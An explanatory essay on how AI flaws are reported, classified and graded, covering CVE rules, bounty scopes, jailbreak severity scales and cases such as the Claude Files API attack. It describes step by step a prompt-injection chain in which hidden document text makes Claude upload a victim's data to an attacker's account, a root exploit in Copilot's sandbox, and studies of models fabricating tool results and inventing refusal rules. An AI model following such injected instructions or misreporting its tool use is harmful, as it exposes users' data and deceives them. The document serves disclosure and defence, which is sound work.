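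Vendors say that scope rules determine what they pay for, not what they fix, and this exchange came close to testing that claim directly. With payment not at issue, OpenAI still gave no date for a fix, as far as the advisory shows, and gave a second reason for the rejection, which was that the flaw was in an optional part of Codex. That reason has some force because such a flaw threatens fewer people. It could justify a lower priority, but it doesn't mean that the sandbox worked.

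Publishing was one option. A researcher can also ask for a CVE number over the vendor's objection. OpenAI is authorized to number flaws in its own products, and under the CVE rules the most suitable issuer, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to decide. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public:

- If it is public, and the vendor refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another issuer to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
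- If it is not public and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must go through the CVE Program's dispute process.
- If it is not public and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't number it, the researcher can go straight to an issuer of last resort.

A researcher who gets an "out of scope" reply can't tell which of the last two situations applies, because the reply leaves open whether there is a vulnerability. The rules also give researchers a reason to go public early, since the 72-hour limits apply only to public flaws.

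The rules tend to favor assigning numbers. Other issuers should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for accepting a denial. An issuer can't refuse a number solely because the product uses AI. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number.

In practice, a researcher may wait a long time. MITRE, the CVE Program's secretariat, is one issuer of last resort. It can overrule a vendor in its part of the program after a valid dispute, but the request then joins the ordinary queue without priority. In January 2026, before the current rules took effect, the CVE Board (2026) discussed in its minuted meeting a vendor that had denied a flaw. Another issuer took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. Board members complained that such disputes run through long email threads that are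 hard to track. They also clarified that the 72-hour expectation for assigning a number began only once someone had determined that a vulnerability existed, not when the researcher reported it.

MITRE says disputes are common with vendors that assign CVE numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. OpenAI, for example, assigns them only to flaws that are exploitable and important, mostly in software it distributes and generally not on its own servers. An escape from ChatGPT's hosted code interpreter might therefore never get a number, even if OpenAI fixed it the same day. Codex runs on users' computers, so the policy's general exclusion of server flaws would not explain a refusal to assign a number to a Codex flaw. The Zero Day Initiative's advisory lists no CVE number.

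A vendor that loses the argument can have its objection added to the record, which then carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation. An older page of the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* justifies this by noting that one person's vulnerability may be "another person's intended functionality". The tag rarely leads to removal. For 2025, runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found that 18 published records with the tag were later rejected, while about 85% stayed in the catalog.

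## The case for a separate category of AI flaws

A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon can endanger people who have never used the product. But a report of it is unlikely to get a CVE number, and CVSS can't be used to rate it, because the prompt doesn't damage any computer system.

Some researchers therefore want a separate category for these failures, with its own reporting channel, tests and severity scale. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) calls such failures "flaws", meaning unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope.

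Cattell and colleagues start from the fact that people expect models to make mistakes. If a spam filter misses one email, the vendor learns almost nothing from a report about it, and even thousands of missed emails may only require new training data. But a reliable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. So the evidence for most failures has to be statistical, although Cattell and colleagues accept that a vendor may consider some failures intolerable even once.

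An engineer can often fix a program by correcting the faulty line, but a model may need to be retrained or limited to fewer uses. People using a hosted model usually can't see which version it is, so a researcher who fails to repeat a result may not know whether the vendor fixed the problem or the first result was a fluke.

Most vendor policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, and even an alarming report can fail to get a human reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a case from October 2025, when Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper sent it to the address that xAI's bounty rules give for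 model issues and got only an automated reply.

### The programs at OpenAI, Anthropic and 0DIN

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The program accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. For other harmful actions by an agent, the researcher must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce only rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular dangers, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to join.

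The 50% rule gives the triage team something to check, which is useful because a model can produce almost anything once, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an injection works one time in ten, and an agent reads the attacker's text seven times while sorting an inbox. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. An attacker who sends the text to a thousand people can also do harm with a success rate well below 50%.

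OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second requirement excludes many of the failures for which Cattell and colleagues wanted a channel, since fixing them means retraining the model, which is hardly a discrete step.

Anthropic does pay for jailbreaks that are broad enough. A mid-2025 comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades such companies on safety, listed an Anthropic program that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain. By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers was open only to researchers it had accepted. These researchers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement that covered even jailbreaks Anthropic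 had already fixed.

Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is almost the reverse. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. Researchers can tell other affected vendors, and they can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber program after a dispute with the US government over one of its models.

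Mozilla's 0DIN program buys reports of flaws in other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a "guardrail jailbreak", $2,500 for a sandbox escape, which 0DIN calls an "interpreter jailbreak", and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. It also lists $100 for extracting a system prompt, but marks that category "N/A" for every model 0DIN covers.

The table applies these published rules to four invented reports. The programs might decide otherwise in a real case.

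| Report | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic's jailbreak programs | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt gets a recipe for an illegal drug | Out of scope | Too narrow for the universal jailbreak bounty | Nothing if the model is Claude; $500–$1,000 if it is GPT-5 |
| A method unlocks answers to many questions about chemical weapons | Out of scope, unless a private program covers it | Up to $25,000 under the 2025 terms | $500–$1,000 |
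| Hidden text makes an agent send away the user's files in three of ten tries | Below the 50% threshold | A matter for the security program | Perhaps $5,000, as "content manipulation" |
| Code escapes the sandbox and reads another customer's data | Rerouted to the Security Bug Bounty | A matter for the security program | $2,500 |

A researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak could earn at least 25 times as much from Anthropic's top award as from 0DIN. The drug recipe might earn money or nothing, depending on which company's model produced it. Neither difference is good evidence of how dangerous the answers were.

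### How to grade a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in the summer of 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which means informational, to CJS-4, which means critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? If a search engine, a standard scanner or a weaker model would give the same help, the score is low.
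- **Breadth.** Does the technique work for one task or for many? A jailbreak that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero here.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? One that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? A public one gets the full score.

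If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or repeatable it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise, for instance if a fix will take a long time.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall as other tools improve, even if nobody fixes it. This scoring makes sense for a team deciding what to fix first, but a low score isn't evidence of strong safeguards.

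*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a similar scale for the US government. The scale also covers depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, over a long conversation, or while an agent carries out an extended task. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail well before an agent could complete an attack.

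An assessor also has to check what happens in the deployed product. Some vendors surround a model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, works this way. If a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Someone who gets around Fable 5's own refusal may therefore still be blocked by the classifiers, and a screenshot may show the weaker model's answer.

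### Two claims about Claude Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. They posted screenshots and what they said was its system prompt, and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said Pliny had persuaded the model to answer requests it would normally refuse in conversation, a well-known weakness of language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards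 to produce truly dangerous content.

The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. By the usual definition, a bypass counts as a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for a bypass of the core safeguards that gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) used the term more loosely and described the jailbreaks reported so far as "minor". That is a better reply to Pliny than denying that there was a jailbreak. But the important question is how much the answers would help an attacker, and the reply leaves that to Anthropic's own examination of the outputs.

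A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

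Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". When it repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. Willison noted in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that she thought it showed "the model working as intended" for defense. But the administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS considered the severity still contested on June 26. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had a "supposed safe version" whose restriction "was bypassed within days".

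If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero on the CJS scale. But Anthropic drafted that scale with Amazon and other partners after the dispute began, and it ran the tests itself. The tests are still good evidence, because anyone with access to the other models and the report could repeat them. They also explain more than the word "narrow" does, because a narrow jailbreak could still be dangerous if it gave an attacker something no other tool could.

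Anthropic changed the product anyway. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding and debugging requests. Advocates of a separate category have this sort of repair in mind. It made the product worse for people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak, and it doesn't guarantee protection against the next one.

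### The Claude Files API case

A vendor that separates safety from security has to classify each report, and a mistake can cause it to overlook a serious one. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, ran into this problem in October 2025.

Anthropic had recently given the code interpreter in its Claude app limited network access, which its code execution tool for developers doesn't have. By default, code could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mainly for installing software. Rehberger noticed that the list included Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could use it:

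1. The victim asks Claude to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. Claude follows them and copies private data, such as the victim's last conversation, into a file in the sandbox.
3. Code in the sandbox uploads the file to Anthropic with the attacker's access key.
4. The file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes. Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. By October 30 Anthropic had reversed the decision and blamed a "process hiccup". The reversal came after Rehberger had published the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

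The report described an attacker, a separate victim and a loss of confidentiality, so it should have passed the ordinary test for a vulnerability. The attack did depend on the model following hidden instructions, which probably explains the label. But Rehberger also proposed that the flaw could be fixed without changing the model, by blocking communication between the sandbox and any Anthropic account except the logged-in user's.

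OpenAI's 50% rule would also have been a poor fit for this report. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for a long time before Rehberger found a reliable version. The gap in the network rule was there throughout, and the only thing that varied was whether Claude followed the instructions to use it.

The flaw was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files on a user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration in which hidden text in an uploaded document made Cowork send a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to an attacker's account, without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged the underlying flaw but not fixed it. TechNadu's *Anthropic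 Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response.

Anthropic later explained that it fixed the problem by putting a proxy, a program that inspects network traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products*, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The code had contacted only an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves everything a program can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account.

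The wrong label caused a five-day delay. PromptArmor's demonstration came about eleven weeks after Rehberger's report, and Anthropic had accepted such flaws as in scope for most of that time, so better sorting alone would not have protected Cowork's first users. The early closure damaged Anthropic's credibility more than users' security, because a researcher who took the first answer as final might never have learned it was wrong.

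### Public rubrics and a clearinghouse

Researchers often have to classify a report before any vendor sees it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Some systems accepted only vulnerabilities, while others accepted only incidents that had already caused harm. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill out a different form for each company.

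Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting needed to be simpler and work across organizations. They later built FLARE-AI, a tool that accepts reports of every kind of AI flaw. Researchers answer a few questions to classify the flaw, then provide only the details that matter for that type. They can use the tool to send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download it and send it themselves. This would save a lot of duplicate work, but each recipient still applies its own rules, so OpenAI could still reject a jailbreak reported through FLARE-AI.

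*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system in which organizations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3. The proposal also includes safe harbor, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules in good faith. This protection matters for jailbreak research because looking for harmful answers usually violates the vendor's terms of use.

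Other proposals would give vendors less control over what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues want vendors to publish a fuller statement of what each model is for, so that researchers can compare its behavior with a written standard. Because a vendor could write that statement narrowly to avoid blame, the scope would expand to include common uses the vendor hadn't foreseen, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

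Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its severity rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Researchers could appeal a grade to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and it would appear in published statistics. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year and grade them by one standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies. After developers had a limited time to fix the problem, the clearinghouse would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund supplied by the developers.

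Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated software vulnerability reports among vendors since 1988. Both have a stake in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Their complaint about self-grading is still sound, because a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. A clearinghouse funded by the same companies could face some of the same pressure, and its collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. CNAS would have US government bodies assess jailbreaks instead, which would avoid dependence on company money, but the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute.

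The main objection to a separate category is that it sorts flaws by mechanism, while users care about what was broken. If a stranger gets their files, it doesn't matter to them whether the cause was a coding error or a manipulated model. Rehberger distinguished safety from security this way: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On that view, the Claude Files API report belonged with security from the start, and having a second category made it easier to reject.

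The objection is convincing for data theft, damaged files and sandbox escapes, where the ordinary security properties already describe the harm. It doesn't solve the problem of the chemical weapons prompt, where the person typing is the adversary but CVSS can't measure the danger to the public. Jailbreaks of that kind need their own severity scale, though they may not need a separate reporting channel. In April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* as a numbered vulnerability note, the format it uses for flaws in ordinary software.

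## Did it happen? Telling real execution from invented output

Classifying a report as a security or safety issue is pointless if the event it describes never happened. Even if a chatbot really ran a command, it may have made up the password that the command supposedly revealed.

### A Linux machine that did not exist

ChatGPT had no tool for running code when OpenAI released it in late 2022. That December, Jonas Degrave told it to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. Degrave then created a file, read it back, and got a correct list of the first ten prime numbers. Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, called the results "surprisingly realistic". Degrave eventually got answers from an imaginary copy of ChatGPT over an imaginary internet.

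A language model predicts text, and its training data includes many tutorials that show commands with their results, so it can write plausible results for commands without running them. Other people who tried the prompt found mistakes that a real machine wouldn't make. ChatGPT counted ten bytes in a nine-byte file. One user stored a single letter in each of four files, and a few commands later ChatGPT printed letters that nobody had stored. The correct answers didn't prove that any code had run, since ChatGPT could have learned the first ten primes from textbooks.

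### The README file in GPT-4's sandbox

In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a code interpreter, so commands in a chat could now really run. Some users thought they had broken in.

*Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter* describes about 20 hours of experiments that May. When asked about its limits, GPT-4 listed rules that the author then got it to break. It opened system files outside the folders its stated rules limited it to, and it ran system commands, which it had listed as something it couldn't do. A file saved in one conversation also turned up in another by the same user, although the stated rules included that nothing carried over between conversations.

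The sandbox also contained a README, a text file that introduces a piece of software, with the line "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system". A developer who had helped build the feature replied to the post that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was meant to be a security boundary. Some rules were meant to keep the model from damaging the user's own machine, while the lack of internet access protected other people. The files carried over because OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, which the developer agreed was "a bit surprising".

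So the commands were real, but after a commenter objected that GPT-4 was no authority on its own environment, the author conceded that at least a third of the supposed constraints were probably invented. A user who gets past an invented rule can easily mistake this for breaking a security control. In *Is this a server leakage?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, ChatGPT refused to run a harmless system command "for security and sandboxing reasons", then ran it when the user insisted. In another thread, *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, one user wondered whether a list of server files was invented. The participants stopped worrying once they had opened the README.

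A model can also be wrong about where real text came from. In *Did GPT-4 Code Interpreter Escape From Its Sandbox?*, Ivers describes uploading four proposal templates and asking GPT-4 to merge them. Partway through, it began to treat the files as a German text, and then as four documents about AI research. Ivers suspected that the documents came from another user's sandbox, but found the sources of two of them on public websites. After talking with Willison, Ivers concluded that GPT-4 had matched the names of the uploaded files to documents in its training data.

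### Figueroa's tour of ChatGPT's container

The same sandbox was in the news again in November 2024. Marco Figueroa, who manages AI bug bounty programs at Mozilla, including 0DIN, described exploring it at length in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (2024).

Figueroa's investigation began by accident in May 2024, when a request for ChatGPT to reorganize some Python code returned the error "directory not found". The error suggested that the code had run on a machine with real folders. Figueroa thought the Linux command for listing folders would probably produce only a definition of the command, and typed "list files /" instead. ChatGPT returned the top-level folders of a Debian system. A folder deeper in the system had "openai_internal" in its name and held configuration files.

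Figueroa next uploaded a script that prints "Hello, World!", ran it, moved it to another folder, and listed that folder to confirm the move. The greeting alone would be weak evidence that the script ran, because any model can predict it. The unexpected error and the moved file are stronger evidence. BleepingComputer's *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS playbook data* describes an independent test in which its reporters uploaded their own script to search the sandbox for text files.

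The commands were real, but they did not reach anything outside the sandbox. BleepingComputer could not open the system administrator's folder or the file that stores password data, and it found no way to escape to the host. This is modest evidence that the sandbox is strong, because Figueroa had avoided uploading malicious scripts for legal reasons, and someone who tried to break out might have got further.

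Figueroa went to Bugcrowd hoping for a bounty of up to $20,000 and found that OpenAI's rules excluded code run in the sandbox. The published report accepts this exclusion and calls the behavior a feature. But in an interview for Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, Figueroa called it "a pure design flaw", said the capabilities were undocumented, and warned that the exposed details might one day help someone escape the sandbox. OpenAI told Dark Reading that none of the behavior was a vulnerability or unexpected, and that the research contained "technical inaccuracies".

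BleepingComputer also doubted that OpenAI had intended so much access, since users could corrupt the sandbox by moving files. But the README had described this access as expected a year and a half earlier, and the damage would stay in the user's own sandbox. The complaint about documentation is fairer, though better documentation would resolve it.

Figueroa demonstrated one effect on a second account. When a user shared a conversation, the recipient could also access a file stored in the conversation's sandbox. This was not a break-in, because the user had chosen to share the conversation, but many people would not expect their files to be shared too.

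### Files that builders put into custom GPTs

The most contested part of the report concerns other people's files. Users can build and publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and reference documents. Figueroa got 0DIN's custom GPT to reveal its instructions and pack its documents into a zip file for download.

Here the person chatting and the person who may be harmed are different. A company might upload an internal price list so its GPT can answer questions about products, and a competitor might download the whole list. Figueroa told Dark Reading that people had put confidential material from their organizations into custom GPTs, thinking nobody else could get it.

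OpenAI replied by pointing to its warnings. In its documentation, it tells builders to leave out anything they don't want users to know. On the upload page, it warns that conversations may include file contents and that "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled."

Because builders see that sentence, a download doesn't break any promise OpenAI made to them. The design is still awkward for anyone who wants a GPT to use a document without handing over the original. OpenAI could let builders choose which files the code interpreter may open. For now, the files are exposed, but "escape" is the wrong label. The documents are ordinary uploads, and taking them reveals nothing about how OpenAI's model works internally, although Dark Reading also described them as the structure that defines how the model "thinks".

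### Why a working tool doesn't settle the matter

Most chatbots can now run code, but the results they give are not always real. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, depending on the model.

In 469 of the study's wrong runs by commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool request and final answer in the same response. The surrounding software stopped when it detected a final answer, so it never ran the tool, and the result in the answer was only the model's prediction. One model called tools in 61% of its runs with this software and 93.5% with a different interface, so a rate measured in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another.

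A tool can also run and return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) built 1,024 such test cases for *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or blamed a policy or limitation that didn't exist, much as GPT-4 had in 2023. The models never did either when the tool reported an error. When it reported success but returned damaged or missing data, the rate reached 45.3%. A vendor can therefore prevent some false alarms by making failed commands return a clear error.

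Language models sometimes report scientific calculations that were never run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored responses for claims that a computer had run a calculation. The search flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed that ten of them described runs that never happened. The search looked only for certain wording, so it probably missed others.

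### How to check a claim

None of the following checks requires access to the vendor's systems. Each answers a different question, so a serious report usually needs several.

1. **Open the record of what ran.** Many products show the code and its output separately from the model's reply. If the record contains no command, the model wrote the "result" itself. A box of terminal text inside the reply doesn't count, because Degrave's imaginary machine produced the same thing.

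2. **Repeat the request in a fresh session.** In the original conversation, the model can see what it wrote earlier and may simply stay consistent with it. In a new one, invented file names and passwords often change. Matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. The user who started *Is this a server leakage?* argued that GPT-4 couldn't be inventing details of its machine because they were the same every time. The details were real, but the argument was bad. A model will also name the same capital of France every time, and the standard folders of a Linux system are nearly as predictable.

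3. **Ask for a result that the model can't guess.** The tester can fill a file with a few megabytes of random data and calculate its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte changes. The tester then uploads the file and asks the chatbot for the hash. The chance of guessing just the first eight characters is 1 in 16⁸, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A match shows that code read the file, though not on which machine.

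4. **Compare the machine's details with the vendor's.** The identifying command in OpenAI's bounty rules is "uname -a", which prints the kernel's name and version. In the sample output that Willison copied from the rules, a sandbox reports Linux version 4.4.0 with a date of January 10, 2016. Two more commands should show that "sandbox" is the current user and the only one running programs. If everything matches, the tester has no evidence of an escape. A mismatch doesn't prove one, since OpenAI may have updated the sandbox or the model may have invented the line. The model could also recite the correct line from memory, because people have been posting it online since 2023.

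5. **Send a request to a server that the tester controls.** The address should include a long random string, so that a visit from a search engine can't be mistaken for the test. A model can describe a web page it never contacted, but it can't add an entry to the server's log without sending something. The tester also has to rule out other senders, such as the tester's own browser or the chatbot's separate search tool. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 ran code meant to contact other machines, but the author never got it to connect. An empty log doesn't exclude every route, as Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* showed for ChatGPT in 2026.

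6. **Compare the "leaked" text across runs and accounts, and search for it online.** Text that changes completely each time is probably invented. Text that stays the same has a source, but the source may be a public web page in the training data. To test for a leak between users, a researcher can put a random phrase, which can't have been in the training data, into one test account and try to get it out through another.

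The last check is hardest to use after an accidental discovery, when the reporter has a page of strange text and cannot reproduce it.

### An apparent leak from an empty request

On May 29, 2025, a pseudonymous researcher told OpenAI that people could see chat responses meant for other users (requilence, 2025). The researcher had been using an OpenAI model to transcribe recordings close to the 1,500-second limit. The model sometimes returned fluent text on unrelated subjects, in various languages, instead of a transcript or an error.

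One response was a detailed financial report on a Kazakh company. Without web search, a request for the same report produced a reply that ChatGPT didn't have the company's figures. The researcher took this as proof that the report came from another person's session with web search on. But a model's statements about what information it has are no more reliable than GPT-4's statements about its rules.

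OpenAI explained that its software had cut some overlong recordings down to nothing, so the model received an empty request. The model picked a random first token (a word or piece of a word), then a likely next one, and continued until it had a complete reply. The researcher then noticed that most of the report's figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, and did not match public filings, and a correction and an apology followed.

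OpenAI had a bug to fix, but the bug had not exposed anyone's data. A person at OpenAI first replied on July 16, 48 days after the report and one day after the researcher went public.

### What OpenAI confirmed about the medical data report

A vendor can also dismiss a report that turns out to describe a real flaw. In *URGENT*, a disclosure on Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes and receiving what looked like another person's medical information. The title attributes this to prompt injection, but Uzonyi says no attack was involved.

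Bugcrowd's record shows that a reviewer closed the first report as "Not reproducible", said it contained too little information, and asked for proof of impact. A related report was marked as a duplicate. After a further submission, OpenAI and Bugcrowd reopened the case because a broader internal review had confirmed a technical problem. The report eventually received a P1 rating, Bugcrowd's highest priority, and a $2,000 award.

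Uzonyi's abstract goes further and states that OpenAI confirmed the text as authentic data from an unrelated user. The body of the same disclosure contradicts this:

| Claim | What OpenAI confirmed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT produced unexpected text that appeared sensitive and unrelated to the conversation | Yes |
| There was an underlying technical problem | Yes, "only in narrow conditions", and OpenAI fixed it |
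| The text was authentic and belonged to another user | No |
| The text contained personal or health information | No |
| The cause was a shared cache or a faulty search of uploaded files | No; these are Uzonyi's untested hypotheses |

OpenAI has been more specific about a leak before. IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023) reports OpenAI's announcement that a bug might have revealed payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In the 2026 case, OpenAI acknowledged a flaw but did not say whether any user data had leaked.

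The award and the top priority make it unlikely that OpenAI saw only harmless invented text, but they don't prove that the medical record was real. The case is therefore good evidence that a reviewer wrongly closed a valid report, but weaker evidence of a privacy breach. Uzonyi infers from the closure as "Not reproducible" that the reviewer called the text a hallucination, but the available record doesn't show this.

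Uzonyi argues that detailed, consistent personal data should count as a sign of a real leak, because a model would be unlikely to invent it. The Kazakh financial report is a counterexample, since it was detailed and concerned an obscure company but was invented. Uzonyi's proposed remedy doesn't depend on that argument. It is for vendors to compare such text with their own records before closing a report, because outsiders can't and a rare fault may never recur when someone tries to reproduce it.

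### The Gemini "meltdown"

*Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article posted on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face on June 5, accuses Google of using the word "hallucination" to hide a leak. The author says they asked Gemini, through Google Search, to print 1.5 million copies of the letter A and then tell ten jokes. By this account, Gemini instead produced website code, machine learning datasets and a personal blog post by someone in the UK, along with real names and email addresses. The author says that asking for ten million letters did not have this effect.

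The author quotes Google's closing status as "Intended Behavior", and Google's reviewer saw no clear attack scenario. The author's summary of the decision uses the word "hallucination". The author also says that Google quietly fixed the problem and that it did the same after more than ten similar reports.

All of this is the author's claim, and the evidence for a leak is weak. Models invent working code and coherent personal stories every day, though the article argues that they don't. The code in the article is for a button that opens a billing page, and a model could easily write that code from scratch. The blog post may be real text that Gemini memorized in training. That could still be a privacy problem, but it would not mean that Gemini had opened another user's session or Google's internal files.

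The author also argues that "The patch defines the bug." But a patch isn't enough to show that the output was real, since OpenAI fixed its transcription bug even though the alarming text was invented. The timing of the fix is also unclear. The article first places it almost immediately after the report, but elsewhere describes a gradual improvement that ended more than a month before publication and before the argument with Google's reviewers. The day-by-day timeline at the end, which puts the secret patch on day four, is labeled as fiction.

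The article includes 20 redacted screenshots but doesn't trace any passage to an original document. Matching one passage to a document that was never public would be stronger evidence than all the screenshots.

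## What was reached? Root in a container compared with control of the host

Two different teams of researchers, one in 2025 and one in 2026, ran commands as root in Microsoft Copilot's code sandbox, and Microsoft fixed the flaws they had used. The 2025 team found nothing of value, but for the 2026 team, root inside the container was an early step in an attack that reached the host and then a victim's email and files.

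### Root with nothing to find

In April 2025 Microsoft added a Python sandbox to Copilot Enterprise, a business version of its assistant. In *How we Rooted Copilot*, Bernard (2025) describes exploring this sandbox for the security company Eye Security. Copilot ran Bernard's commands under an ordinary user account, and the container allowed no outgoing network traffic.

A maintenance script in the container ran as root. Every two seconds it started a standard Linux program by name, without specifying the program's folder. Linux looks for a bare name in a list of folders, called the search path, and runs the first match. The ordinary account could add files to a folder listed before the real program's folder. Bernard put a program with the same name there, and the script ran it as root.

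Bernard said root access gained "Absolutely nothing!" The administrator's folder was empty, there were no interesting logs, and Microsoft had patched every known way to break out of the container. There might still have been an unknown way, but Bernard doesn't claim to have found one.

Microsoft rated the flaw moderate, a label it uses when other factors greatly reduce a flaw's impact. Its severity guide for online services bases the rating mainly on the data an attacker could reach. A flaw is critical if it lets an ordinary user see another customer's sensitive data, and moderate if it exposes only non-sensitive data the user has no permission to see. Bernard's container held no sensitive data, so the rating seems fair.

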